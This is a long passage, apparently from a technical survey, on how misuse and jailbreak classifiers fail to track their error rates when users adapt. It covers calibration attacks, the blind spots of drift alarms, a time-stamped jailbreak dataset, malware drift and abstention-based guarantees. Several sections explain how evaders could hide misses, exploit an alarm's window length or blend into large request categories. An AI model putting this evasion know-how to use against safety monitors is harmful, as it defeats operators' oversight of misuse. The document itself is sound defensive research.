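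Galil and El-Yaniv did not calculate any error estimates, however. Their alterations lowered confidence in the correct answers, which were the majority, so an estimator might well have overestimated the number of errors. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, distinguish four aims for an adversary who leaves the answers unchanged: lowering confidence, raising it, making each answer's confidence as misleading as possible, and making confidence random. They tested all four on image classifiers, including one for German traffic signs, and found that existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations.

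They also prove that the expected calibration error can reach at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. The adversary gets there by raising the confidence of every wrong answer to 100% and lowering that of every correct answer to 1/K, the lowest value at which it can remain the answer. Suppose a classifier has two classes and 90% accuracy, and the adversary can push confidence all the way to its limits:

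| Adversary's aim | Average confidence | Estimated error | True error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower all confidence | 50% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Raise all confidence | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Mislead as much as possible | 55% | 45% | 10% | 55 points |

Of the three aims, raising all confidence does the least damage by the usual measure of calibration, but it is the only one that hides errors. The other two would make an estimator report four or five times the true error, which would presumably lead the operator to investigate. Obadinma and colleagues propose a defence that scales low confidence up. They reason that a good classifier is usually right and that adversaries do most harm by lowering its confidence. Against users who want their misses to look safe, this defence would lower the estimated error further.

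Users of a chat service can only influence their own conversations, so they cannot lower the classifier's confidence in its correct answers about other people's. But hiding misses only requires high confidence in those misses. Galil and El-Yaniv say that one practical weakness of their method is that the adversary has to know the true labels. This is a serious obstacle with a large collection of other people's images, but not for someone sending a harmful request, who knows what the request is for and sees whether it got through.

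In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, Kalita and Singh (2026) altered images with a standard attack designed to make classifiers err, not to mislead error estimators. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255. When they compared random pairs of one altered and one untouched image, the untouched image had the higher confidence in only 37% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were uninformative. The classifier therefore tended to be more confident on altered images, which would tend to make an estimator based on average confidence more optimistic.

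The same study tested a check that makes six mild changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and records whether the answer stays the same and how much the confidence changes. This check ranked the untouched image as more trustworthy in 83% of pairs. On ordinary images, however, it detected mistakes less well than plain confidence did, and for one group of models it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. An adversary that also aims for stable answers can evade the check, but it fools the classifier much less often.

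An operator could try something similar with text by rewording each conversation slightly and classifying it again. This would probably catch requests that passed because of one odd turn of phrase. It probably would not catch requests in phrasing B, because the classifier never learned that phrasing and a slightly reworded request would still use it.

### What drift alarms cannot see

A *drift alarm* signals when recent inputs differ statistically from a reference set. It does not estimate an error rate, but an operator could use it to decide when to check an old error rate or a label-free estimate. Most alarms compare inputs from two time periods, such as this week and last week.

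Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, identify the changes that such a comparison misses. Suppose traffic is a mixture of two kinds, with f(t) the share of the first kind at time t, and the alarm has unlimited data and can detect any difference between its two windows. Then the alarm never goes off if and only if f has the same average in both windows of every pair it compares. The changes it misses depend on the choice of reference, as the table shows for a current window of length l.

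| Reference window | Changes the alarm misses |
|---|---|
| The period of length l just before the current window | Any pattern that repeats every l |
| A fixed initial period | Any pattern that afterwards repeats every l, with the same average as the initial period |
| Everything before the current window | Any variation in the initial period, if the mix then stays constant at its average |

With seven-day windows, for example, an alarm of the first type cannot detect harmful requests that come only at weekends, because every window contains exactly one weekend. Operators may choose such windows on purpose. Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly rhythms. With one-day windows they detected the weekends, whereas with one-week windows they mainly detected the leak. One-week windows would likewise keep a chat service's alarm from responding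 to the weekly rhythm of ordinary users, but the alarm would also miss misuse with the same rhythm.

Combining alarms leaves fewer changes undetected, because a change goes undetected only if every alarm misses it. Seven-day and five-day windows together miss only patterns that repeat every day. In theory, adding an alarm that compares the present with the whole past closes the remaining gap, because a mix that repeats forever and is eventually constant must always have been constant. Alarms that check for any change within a single window do not have this weakness.

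In simulations with streams of 1,000 data points, these predictions were correct in all but one of 25 combinations of stream and alarm. Comparing two adjacent windows of 100 points failed to detect one repeating stream, as did using a fixed reference of 100 points, but a fixed reference of 150 points detected it at once. Hinder and colleagues caution that such streams may be numerically unstable, which suggests that a real adversary would find it hard to maintain the exact pattern. To stay hidden, the pattern must also have been present from the start. People who discover a new phrasing in March cause a lasting change, which a comparison of February with April would reveal with enough data.

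For a misuse classifier, "enough data" is the harder condition to meet. After one week of copying, conversations in phrasing B rise from 500 to 644. Chance alone typically changes the count by about 34 between two such weeks, so an alarm that counts phrasing B would detect the rise. If the evaders present their requests as crime fiction instead, that category grows from 5,000 to 5,164, where the typical change from chance is about 100. An operator who watched 20 categories of that size would see about two of them change this much in an ordinary week. The evaders can therefore hide in any week, as long as the category they join is large compared with their own number.

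Some alarms are designed to react only to changes that harm the classifier. Ginsberg and colleagues' alarm trains a critic on recent inputs and goes off when the critic disagrees with the classifier more than it would on source data. Marchant and colleagues tested this alarm with five grades of heart disease and found that their improved loss made it more sensitive. With only ten patients, the chance of ranking a shifted group above an unshifted one rose from 82% to 91%. Nobody had chosen those patients to keep the critic's discrepancy low, though, and an adversary who can do that can also keep this alarm from going off.

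Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that misleading a malware classifier and its drift detector together works differently from misleading the classifier alone, and can be harder.

### Possible failures and frequent ones

These experiments provide counterexamples to the general claims that the critic bound is safe against any adversary who makes only small changes and that confidence remains informative as long as accuracy does. An operator who relied on either claim would need another reason to believe that users will not find the inputs for which it fails.

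The experiments don't measure how often a critic bound fails in use. The original bound failed in 10 of 17 cases when half the images were altered and in 1 of 17 when an eighth were, but the researchers chose both shares. The bound would probably have failed more often with a looser limit on the alterations, and less often if the adversary had less information. These figures therefore don't show that a critic bound has a 59% chance of being wrong on next week's traffic, and they don't justify adding a fixed correction to it.

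It is also unclear how much of the damage depends on an adversary who targets the estimator. Most users who evade a misuse classifier only want an answer and have never heard of critics or calibration. Kalita and Singh's results suggest that attacking the classifier alone may be enough, since their adversary did only that and confidence still became misleading. But their adversary kept altering each image for as long as the method allowed, while a person may well stop at the first version of a request that gets through. Such a request could lie just below the flagging threshold, where a confidence-based estimator still counts it as a fraction of an error. If people then share and refine what worked, their requests may move further below the threshold. Which case is more typical depends on how persistent users are and how much they copy from one another, and image experiments do not measure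 either.

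## Time-stamped records of jailbreaks and malware

Researchers can use records of real attacks to study how much attackers copy from one another and how quickly they change their methods. If the attacks have dates, researchers can train a classifier on the early ones and measure how its error rate changes on the later ones. Dated records exist for malware and jailbreak prompts.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

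Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023. Each jailbreak combines a reusable template with a harmful request. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

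The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. A website called JailbreakChat used to list templates and let visitors vote on them, and the Internet Archive kept 188 snapshots of its listings from that period. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. Half the draws simulate novices, who choose a template in proportion to its votes, and half simulate experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. Suppose three templates have 60, 30 and 10 votes and are gaining 0, 5 and 15 votes a day. Novices choose the third template 10% of the time and experienced users choose it 75% of the time, so it makes up 42.5% of the day's draws on average, despite having the fewest votes.

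Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week, using its own predictions as the labels for the new prompts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct human labels for every prompt also gave 0.3%.

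The task was probably easier than it would be on a real service. The jailbreaks and benign prompts mostly come from different sources, so the detector may have learned to distinguish the sources as well as the classes. About one prompt in six is a jailbreak, compared with one harmful conversation in 500 on the invented service.

### When a detector can label its own data

Self-labelling works when each change is small enough that the current detector still recognises the template. Suppose a template has ten sentences, users replace one of them every month, and the detector catches the template if at least seven of its sentences were in the training data. After four months only six of the original sentences remain, so a fixed detector starts to miss the template. A detector that retrains every month has already trained on nine of the ten sentences in each new version, so it labels that version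 correctly and then trains on the new sentence.

This process fails on a template with ten unfamiliar sentences. The detector labels it benign, and retraining on that label makes the detector treat those sentences as evidence that a prompt is benign. The operator gets no warning because the detector's predictions match its own labels.

Piet and colleagues found that self-labelling was much less effective when the detector started with less data or retrained less often. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3% for detectors that started with one week of labelled data instead of a month.

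| Retraining | With its own labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Retraining on only part of the new data to save effort also did slightly worse than not retraining. When the detector started with a full month of data and retrained only on the half of the new prompts it was least sure about, it missed 2.2% at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 2.0% for the detector that never retrained.

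Low prevalence would also make a detector's "harmful" labels less reliable. A detector with a 0.3% miss rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag about 199 harmful and 100 benign conversations a week on the invented service. A third of its "harmful" labels would be wrong, compared with about 0.5% in the jailbreak data.

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that learns from its own labels, had a similar problem. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), it had looked successful, but its performance collapsed when a later study corrected biases in the test data, including an unrealistic ratio of benign apps to malware. Researchers call this self-poisoning. *MORPH* (2024) found that updating an improved version of DroidEvolver with its own labels lowered its F1 score by 2.65%. *LFreeDA* (2025) reports that the errors spread rapidly when the drift is severe.

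Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, measured the damage from wrong labels by deliberately flipping some. On one Android dataset, a score for detecting later malware (with 1 as perfect) fell from about 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong to about 0.56 when 40% were. To reduce the damage, they wait before storing new samples for training, so that the labels have time to settle. This suits malware, because antivirus companies revise their verdicts, but a chat conversation that a detector has let through usually gets no later verdict.

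### Judging a prompt by its effect

For wholly new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests what a prompt does to a model. It has three steps:

1. A filter looks for harmful answers, and the monitor continues only with the prompts that produced them.
2. A language model separates each prompt into a template and a request.
3. The monitor combines the template with ten other harmful requests, sends them to a small model and counts how many different kinds of harm appear in the answers. If there are at least five, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

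At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the retrained detector. But it did much better than the detector on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods of generating jailbreaks that do not occur in the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. These prompts were unfamiliar to the detector, but nobody had optimised them against it.

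The monitor can only examine a jailbreak if the filter flags the answer as harmful. Piet and colleagues reply that a widely used jailbreak will eventually produce an answer that the filter catches. That is a good argument for templates that spread, but a jailbreak written for a single request may produce only one answer for the filter to catch. Even if the filter catches it, the third step will probably clear the prompt, because such a jailbreak often fails with other requests.

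### Which defence the attackers were answering

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers are unaware of the detector or do not try to get around it. The assumption certainly holds for the 2023 data, because the researchers trained the detector afterwards.

The attackers were adapting to the chat models' safety training, not to the detector. AI companies trained their models to resist known jailbreaks, and users looked for new ones that still worked. In Sethi and Kantardzic's terms, the malicious class changed in order to defeat a defence. The record therefore shows drift among adversaries, which lies between natural shift and a response to the detector.

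If the detector had been blocking prompts in 2023, the templates it caught would have stopped working and lost votes. Users would have moved to the templates it missed, so its miss rate would probably have risen above 5.5% without retraining. Self-labelling would also have worked less well, because the surviving templates would have been the ones the detector labelled benign.

The data are also old, and JailbreakChat has closed. The record contains only manually written, single-message jailbreaks that work with many requests. Attacks spread over several messages may change at a different pace.

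### Malware and the classifier that declines to answer

Malware authors have a financial reason to respond to the classifier itself. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková et al., 2024) notes that malware authors can often test their files on the classifier first.

Correct labels arrive late because automated analysis has long queues and human analysts are scarce. One estimate puts an average company's capacity at 80 samples a day. The most common drift alarms monitor the error rate, which can't be calculated without labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) notes that this limits their use for malware.

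Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, let the classifier decline doubtful cases. Their system, Transcendent, adapts a statistical method called conformal prediction:

1. It scores how untypical a new app is of the class that the classifier has assigned to it. With the linear classifier in their main experiment, apps close to the boundary between the classes count as untypical.
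2. It calculates the share of known apps in that class that are at least as untypical.
3. If this share is below a threshold for the class, it rejects the classification and sets the app aside for analysis.

Suppose the classifier labels an app benign, but only 3 of 100 known benign apps are at least as close to the boundary. If the threshold is 10%, Transcendent rejects the label because 3% is below it.

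The main test used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained the classifier and set the thresholds on apps from 2014, aiming to reject less than 15%, then tested it on apps from each of the next 48 months. The table gives F1 scores averaged over those months. The first three rows are versions of Transcendent that differ in how they divide the training data. The last row uses the same division as the third but applies thresholds to the classifier's output probabilities.

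| Method | No rejection | Accepted labels | Rejected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parts, pooled | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| Single split | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Ten splits, majority vote | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. With rejection, the first two versions kept their F1 scores above 0.8 for two years. The classifier would have missed all the malware they rejected. They rejected about 26 apps a day, which the average company could handle.

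The result for stated probabilities counts against average confidence, which uses those probabilities directly. However, Transcendent also starts from the distance to the boundary, which it converts to a ranking within each class. Part of the difference may therefore come from how easy it was to find good thresholds on each scale. The ranking's success suggests that most of the missed malware was close to the boundary, where an estimator such as average thresholded confidence could also have detected it. Barbero and colleagues did not test an estimator of this kind.

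Rejection would create a lot of review work on a chat service. Setting aside 15% of the invented service's traffic would send about 2,100 conversations a day to reviewers. Rejection would also miss malicious inputs that closely resemble benign ones. Barbero and colleagues mention that a new malware family may be indistinguishable from benign apps in the features the classifier uses. Such an app would look typical of the benign class, so it would not be rejected.

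### Retraining when an alarm goes off

An operator could at least use an alarm that needs no labels to decide when to retrain. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested three such alarms on 23,190 Android malware samples from five families. They sorted each family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, 30 for training and 20 for testing.

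The best alarm learns a boundary around one batch and calculates the ratio of samples outside to samples inside. If 5 samples are outside and 45 inside, the ratio is 0.11. If the next batch has 15 outside and 35 inside, the ratio is 0.43, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.2 goes off. The other alarms use changes in how well the samples cluster and a statistical test for differences between batches. The table gives the results for a neural network, averaged over 20 pairs of families, with typical settings for each alarm.

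| When the classifier retrains | Accuracy | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| After every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Boundary alarm | 94.9% | over 65% |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | over 58% |
| Statistical alarm | 93.8% | over 69% |

The alarms preserved most of the benefit of constant retraining with well under half as much retraining. It is less clear that they came at the right times, because the study did not test a fixed schedule with about as much retraining, such as retraining after every third batch.

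The experiment also gave the alarms advantages that an operator would not have. Each classifier distinguished one malware family from another, so there were no benign files and no malware passed as benign. The alarm monitored batches from a single family, which means someone had already identified those files as malware. The researchers retrained the classifiers on correct labels and tuned them on the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound on performance.

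Kalný and colleagues compared drift signals with later accuracy more directly. They measured drift through changes in the rules of decision trees for six Windows malware families. Only one of their configurations, which used two-month windows, gave a positive correlation between drift and loss of accuracy for every pair of families.

### Many copies and a few originals

On a hopeful reading of these records, most attackers copy, so attacks change slowly enough for an estimator to keep up. Bošanský and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: a malware family that is spreading now will probably still be spreading in the next period, and malware writers adopt each other's successful techniques. Alam and colleagues found gradual change in two Android datasets, with lower average confidence for malware than for benign apps. Piet and colleagues' detector also lost confidence in jailbreaks slowly.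 Confidence-based estimators rely on signals like these. The jailbreak record is weaker evidence of copying, though, because the researchers built copying into the simulation when they drew 3,000 prompts from 76 templates.

Bošanský and colleagues also tested whether deliberately altered samples resemble the malware that comes next. Training on such samples made a classifier more robust to alterations but generally didn't prepare it for future malware. Training on samples from a model that had learned how malware changed in the past worked better. In some cases it raised the catch rate by up to 10% on data from the antivirus company Avast, though the improvement on a public dataset was minor. Real malware authors seem mostly to continue what they were doing rather than search for the worst case, which is some reason to think the failures in the image experiments would be less common in practice.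 But good performance under ordinary drift doesn't imply resistance to a determined attacker. *REPLICANT* (2026) compared earlier defences over three years of malware and found that none improved both drift performance and resistance to attack.

A more worrying reading is that a few people who invent new methods may cause most of the harm while hardly affecting the average. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a Windows malware detector on the first three months of a 14-month dataset and tested it on each of the other 11. The standard measure of how well it ranked malware above benign files never fell below 0.9986, where 1 is perfect. But families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. Depending on the month, the detector caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these new families and 97% to 99% of the rest. If it catches 85%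 of malware from new families and 98% of the rest in a month when 18% of malware is new, it still catches 95.7% overall, but the new families account for 62% of the misses.

The jailbreak figures suggest an even more uneven split. Suppose 195 of the invented service's 200 harmful requests use copied templates and 5 use original ones. If the detector misses 0.3% of the copied requests and 86% of the original ones, as it did for GCG, it misses about 5 in total, more than 4 of them original. If the attackers who wrote the five original requests then learn to evade it completely, the overall miss rate rises only from 2.4% to 2.8%.

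None of these records measures each attack's harm, so they cannot show how much those five requests matter. People with a serious purpose probably persist longer than people testing a chatbot's limits, but that is a guess about motives. If it is right, both readings are true of the same service. The operator could have an estimator that tracks the copied attacks quite well and still learn almost nothing about the most dangerous users.

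### Attacks that never enter the record

The records probably make attackers look less successful than they are, because an attack usually has to be noticed before anyone can record it. To check the WildChat prompts in the jailbreak dataset for jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues generated an answer to each prompt, ran a harm filter on the answers and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks. They did not read the other 18,500 or so prompts, and counted them all as benign.

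Any jailbreak among the unread prompts counts as a correct decision if the detector passes it and as a false alarm if the detector flags it. Suppose that 0.5% of the unread prompts are jailbreaks and that the detector passes all of them. A miss rate of 0.3% on 3,900 jailbreaks means 12 misses. The unread jailbreaks would add about 92 more, making the true miss rate 2.6%. Some of the 92 would be failed attempts, since their answers did not look harmful, but others could be successes that the filter missed. The second monitor would miss those too, because it relies on the same filter.

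The votes leave out jailbreaks that people keep to themselves instead of posting on a public website. Piet and colleagues also date each template from the day its votes peaked, so the record omits the earlier period when only a few people knew about it.

Malware labels often depend directly on whether antivirus programs detect the file. In Barbero and colleagues' additional tests, a Windows file counted as malicious if at least 40 antivirus programs had detected it, and a PDF if at least 5 had. A malware author who revises a program until no scanner detects it also keeps it from being labeled malicious, at least until scanners are updated to detect it.

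This bias grows as attackers adapt. Suppose the invented service's operator records every harmful request that the classifier catches and uses the record to test a second classifier. The second classifier also catches 98% of harmful requests in phrasing A and 18% in phrasing B, and its errors are independent of the first one's within each phrasing.

| | First week | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests in phrasing B, true | 10% | 82% |
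| Share in phrasing B, in the record | 2% | 46% |
| Catch rate of the second classifier, true | 90% | 32.4% |
| Catch rate of the second classifier, on the record | 96.4% | 61.6% |

The record overstates the catch rate by about 6 percentage points in the first week and 29 points after copying. The first classifier would have a catch rate of 100% on this record, because the record contains only requests that it caught.

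Label-free estimators have the same problem if their labelled source data come from such a record. Reweighting cannot restore attacks that are missing from the data, and prevalence correction would start from a catch rate that is too high.

Adding the cases that a drift alarm selects may not be enough either. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) reports an example from a classifier that identified devices by their network traffic, which nobody was trying to evade. The researchers labelled the 2.66% of traffic that a drift detector had selected and retrained the classifier on it, but its performance did not fully recover. They suggest that the selected traffic did not represent the new patterns well. A record avoids this bias only if the cases to label are chosen independently of any detector, as in a random sample.

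## Theory: guarantees for arbitrary inputs, at the price of abstention

Every estimator described so far needs some restriction on how the inputs change, and users who adapt can violate that restriction. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, even those an adversary chose with full knowledge of the classifier. In exchange, the classifier may abstain, declining to classify some inputs and handing them to another process, such as human review.

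Abstention alone would not be enough, because an adversary who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence can send it a thousand times. A system that judges each input separately, such as the malware system Transcendent, accepts every copy if it accepts the first. The operator can detect the repetition only by looking at the unlabelled inputs together, so the method needs those inputs as well as the option to abstain.

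### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes a fixed order of events:

1. The operator trains a classifier h on n labelled source inputs.
2. Another n inputs arrive from the same source.
3. The adversary, who knows the labelled data, the classifier, the correct labels and the operator's algorithm, replaces as many of the new inputs as they like.
4. The operator examines the resulting test inputs, without labels, and decides where to abstain.

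Goldwasser and colleagues limit two quantities. The first is errors, the share of all test inputs that the classifier does classify and gets wrong. The second is false abstentions, the share of the inputs from step 2, as they were before the adversary replaced any, on which the classifier would abstain. Limiting only one of them is trivial, since a classifier that always abstains makes no errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, both are at most

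ε = √[(2d/n) · log₂(2n)] + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class of rules from which the operator picks the classifier, meaning the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot pick out the outer two of three points without the middle one.

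For intervals, with n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, ε is 2.7%. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much data, whereas learning without shift takes about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes this slower rate is unavoidable, however many unlabelled inputs the operator has.

The operator can also accept more of one quantity to get less of the other. For the same intervals, the limits are:

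| Errors, at most | False abstentions, at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 70% |

Low prevalence makes these limits much less useful. Harmful conversations are 0.2% of the invented service's traffic, so a 1% limit on errors would hold even if the classifier missed all of them. Reducing both limits to 0.1% would take about 110 million labelled inputs, even for intervals. Linear rules that weigh 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001, and with 100,000 labelled inputs their ε is 59%. The theorem guarantees only these limits, though the actual rates may be far lower.

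### Abstaining where rules disagree

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h to fit all the source labels.
2. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every labelled source input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet set aside.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever c and h differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

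Each round sets aside more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The limit on errors holds because the correct rule fits all the source labels and is therefore one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would not have stopped. This argument holds for every batch of test inputs.

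False abstentions are rare for a different reason. The algorithm never abstains on a labelled source input, so the region where it abstains contains none of the n labelled inputs. That region is unlikely to contain many new inputs from the same source, because the VC dimension limits how many different regions the algorithm could have chosen.

For example, suppose a single number describes each input and the harmful values form one interval. The labelled source inputs are at 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Of 100 test inputs, 30 are at 4, 12 are at 8 and 3 are at 1.5. The other 55 have values that also occur in the source data. The operator sets ε to 5%.

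If the source inputs at 5, 6 and 7 are harmful and the others benign, h might flag everything from 5 to 7. The correct interval could also reach down almost to 3 and up almost to 9. The rule that flags everything from 3.5 to 8.5 therefore fits the source data too, and the classifier abstains on the 42 test inputs where this rule disagrees with h. An interval that contained both 1.5 and 5 would also contain 2 and 3, which are benign, so the 3 inputs at 1.5 must be benign and the classifier makes no errors on the inputs it labels.

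Suppose all the source inputs are benign, as they would be for a new kind of misuse. The classifier passes everything, but a harmful interval could lie in any gap between labelled values. The algorithm abstains on the 30 inputs at 4 in the first round and the 12 at 8 in the second. In the third round the best candidate disagrees on only 3 inputs, so the algorithm stops, and those 3 may be errors. At least 12 of the 42 abstentions are unnecessary, because a single interval containing both 4 and 8 would also contain the benign values between them, but the operator cannot tell which ones without labels.

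A stricter strategy classifies an input only if every rule that fits the source data gives the same answer. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes this as the strategy that abstains least among those that never make an error. In the second case, this strategy would abstain on every value missing from the source data, even without an adversary. Rejectron avoids this by tolerating small disagreements.

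The critic bound uses a similar search but converts the disagreement into a bound on the classifier's error. In the second case, the best critic disagrees with the classifier on 30% of test inputs and no source inputs. The error bound is therefore 30%, before adding the sampling margin, and the classifier still classifies every input. Rejectron instead abstains on 42 inputs and keeps errors below 5%.

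The two methods also share a difficulty in choosing a class of rules. If the class is rich enough to contain the correct rule for text, Rejectron might abstain on almost every new conversation.

### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on images of eight handwritten letters. The adversary took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 steps out of 256. These copies made up half the test set. SelectiveNet, an earlier system that learns from source data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on this test set.

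The simplified method trained a second classifier to distinguish source images from test images, and abstained on images that this classifier recognised as test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and few false abstentions. This is encouraging for misuse detection, because people who misuse a system also repeat what worked. But thousands of near-identical copies are easy to detect, and this adversary did not try to fool the second classifier. The theorem's guarantee also does not cover the simplified method.

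### Requests whose harm depends on intent

The guarantee holds for any inputs, provided that one fixed rule gives the correct label for every input in both the source data and the test data. The rule must belong to a class that the operator knows, and the operator must be able to find the rule in that class that best fits any given set of labels. For many simple classes, no efficient algorithm for this search is known. In practice, people train a neural network instead, without a guarantee that training finds the best rule.

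Goldwasser and colleagues give illegal images as a case where the first assumption is reasonable, because US law defines the category by the image alone. A policy that prohibits certain texts regardless of sender satisfies it for the same reason. Random labelling mistakes are tolerable because extra labelled data can correct them.

The assumption of one fixed rule fails for the earlier question about opening a lock, where the share of askers who are burglars rises from 10% in the source data to 60% in the test data. Rejectron uses only rules that agree with the classifier on the source data, and they all label the question benign because it occurs there. The classifier therefore keeps answering the question and is now wrong on it 60% of the time.

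Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse cases where no rule is perfect but some rule errs on at most a share η of both datasets. They show that no algorithm can always keep the combined rate of errors and false abstentions below √(η/8). If every harmful request to the invented service had an innocent request with the same text, a text-only rule could do no better than pass everything. Then η would be 0.2% and the lower bound would be 1.6%, eight times the share of conversations that are harmful. Even with unlimited data, Rejectron's guarantee would allow errors of up to 13% and false abstentions of up to 25%.

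This version can abstain on inputs that occur in the source data only if they have become much more common, about eight times as common when η is 0.2%. In the earlier example of evaders who present their requests as crime fiction, that category grew by only 3%, so this version could not abstain on it.

### Why abstentions have no ceiling

The theorem limits abstentions on inputs like those in the source data, but not on the inputs that the adversary supplies. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

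abstentions on test inputs ≤ abstentions on source inputs + distance between the two distributions.

The distance (*total variation*) is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. In the second case the limit has to be 100%, because the classifier has no basis for an answer if every test input is unlike anything in the source data.

Adversaries can therefore control how much work the operator's reviewers get. If someone sends the invented service 10,000 strange but harmless messages, the classifier may abstain on all of them, and the few harmful messages end up in the same review queue. The limit on false abstentions gives ordinary users some protection, because it still covers conversations that the adversary did not replace. But a 1% limit could still allow false abstentions on about 1,000 conversations a week.

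Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead give each abstention a fixed price α, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the source data, calculates the cost if that rule were the correct one, and chooses abstentions that make the highest such cost as low as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

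α · (share of inputs altered) + [2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)] / n.

The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which makes a large difference when misuse is rare. For intervals, with 100,000 labelled inputs, 164 altered ones and each abstention counted as a tenth of an error, the combined total of errors and abstentions is at most about 94 errors, so the classifier cannot miss all 164. Rejectron's balanced limit for the same data is more than 2,600 errors. For the linear rule with 1,000 features, however, the new limit is about 35,000 errors. The method also still assumes one fixed labelling rule.

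### Rejecting the whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a coarser form of abstention, in which the algorithm accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, it must provide a classifier with low error on that set. It must also accept with high probability whenever the test inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, which rules out an algorithm that always rejects.

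The main method computes the test-set average of each feature, of each product of two features, and so on up to products of k features. It rejects the test set if any average differs noticeably from its source value. For suitable classes of rules, matching averages imply that a classifier with low source error also has low test error. The method makes no assumption about the test inputs, but it assumes that the source inputs follow a known, regular distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

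This approach is faster than older ones, which measured the distance between source and test data in ways that take exponential time to compute with known algorithms, even for *halfspaces*, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. However, even a tiny change can make it reject the test data. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give versions that accept moderate shifts. They also give the first efficient algorithms for abstaining on individual inputs, again for regular source distributions. These algorithms repeatedly remove regions where nearly all the points are outliers.

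Two papers from May 2026 clarify what efficient algorithms can achieve:

- Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare averages separately for the inputs that the classifier flags and those it passes. This makes abstention on individual inputs much faster for several classes, including rules of the form "these features together, or those features together".
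- Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about the source distribution, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as abstaining on individual inputs. Both are probably intractable even for halfspaces. The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if the operator can obtain labels for inputs of its own choice before deployment.

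In November 2026, Stavropoulos added a lower bound for halfspaces. Even with Gaussian source data, the running time of a broad family of algorithms must grow steeply as the permitted excess error shrinks.

None of this yet gives a chat service a usable certificate. Conversations do not follow a bell curve, and traffic changes a little every week, so a strict test would reject nearly every batch. A tolerant test would accept more of them, but low prevalence would limit its usefulness, as it limits Rejectron's.

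### What an operator could use now

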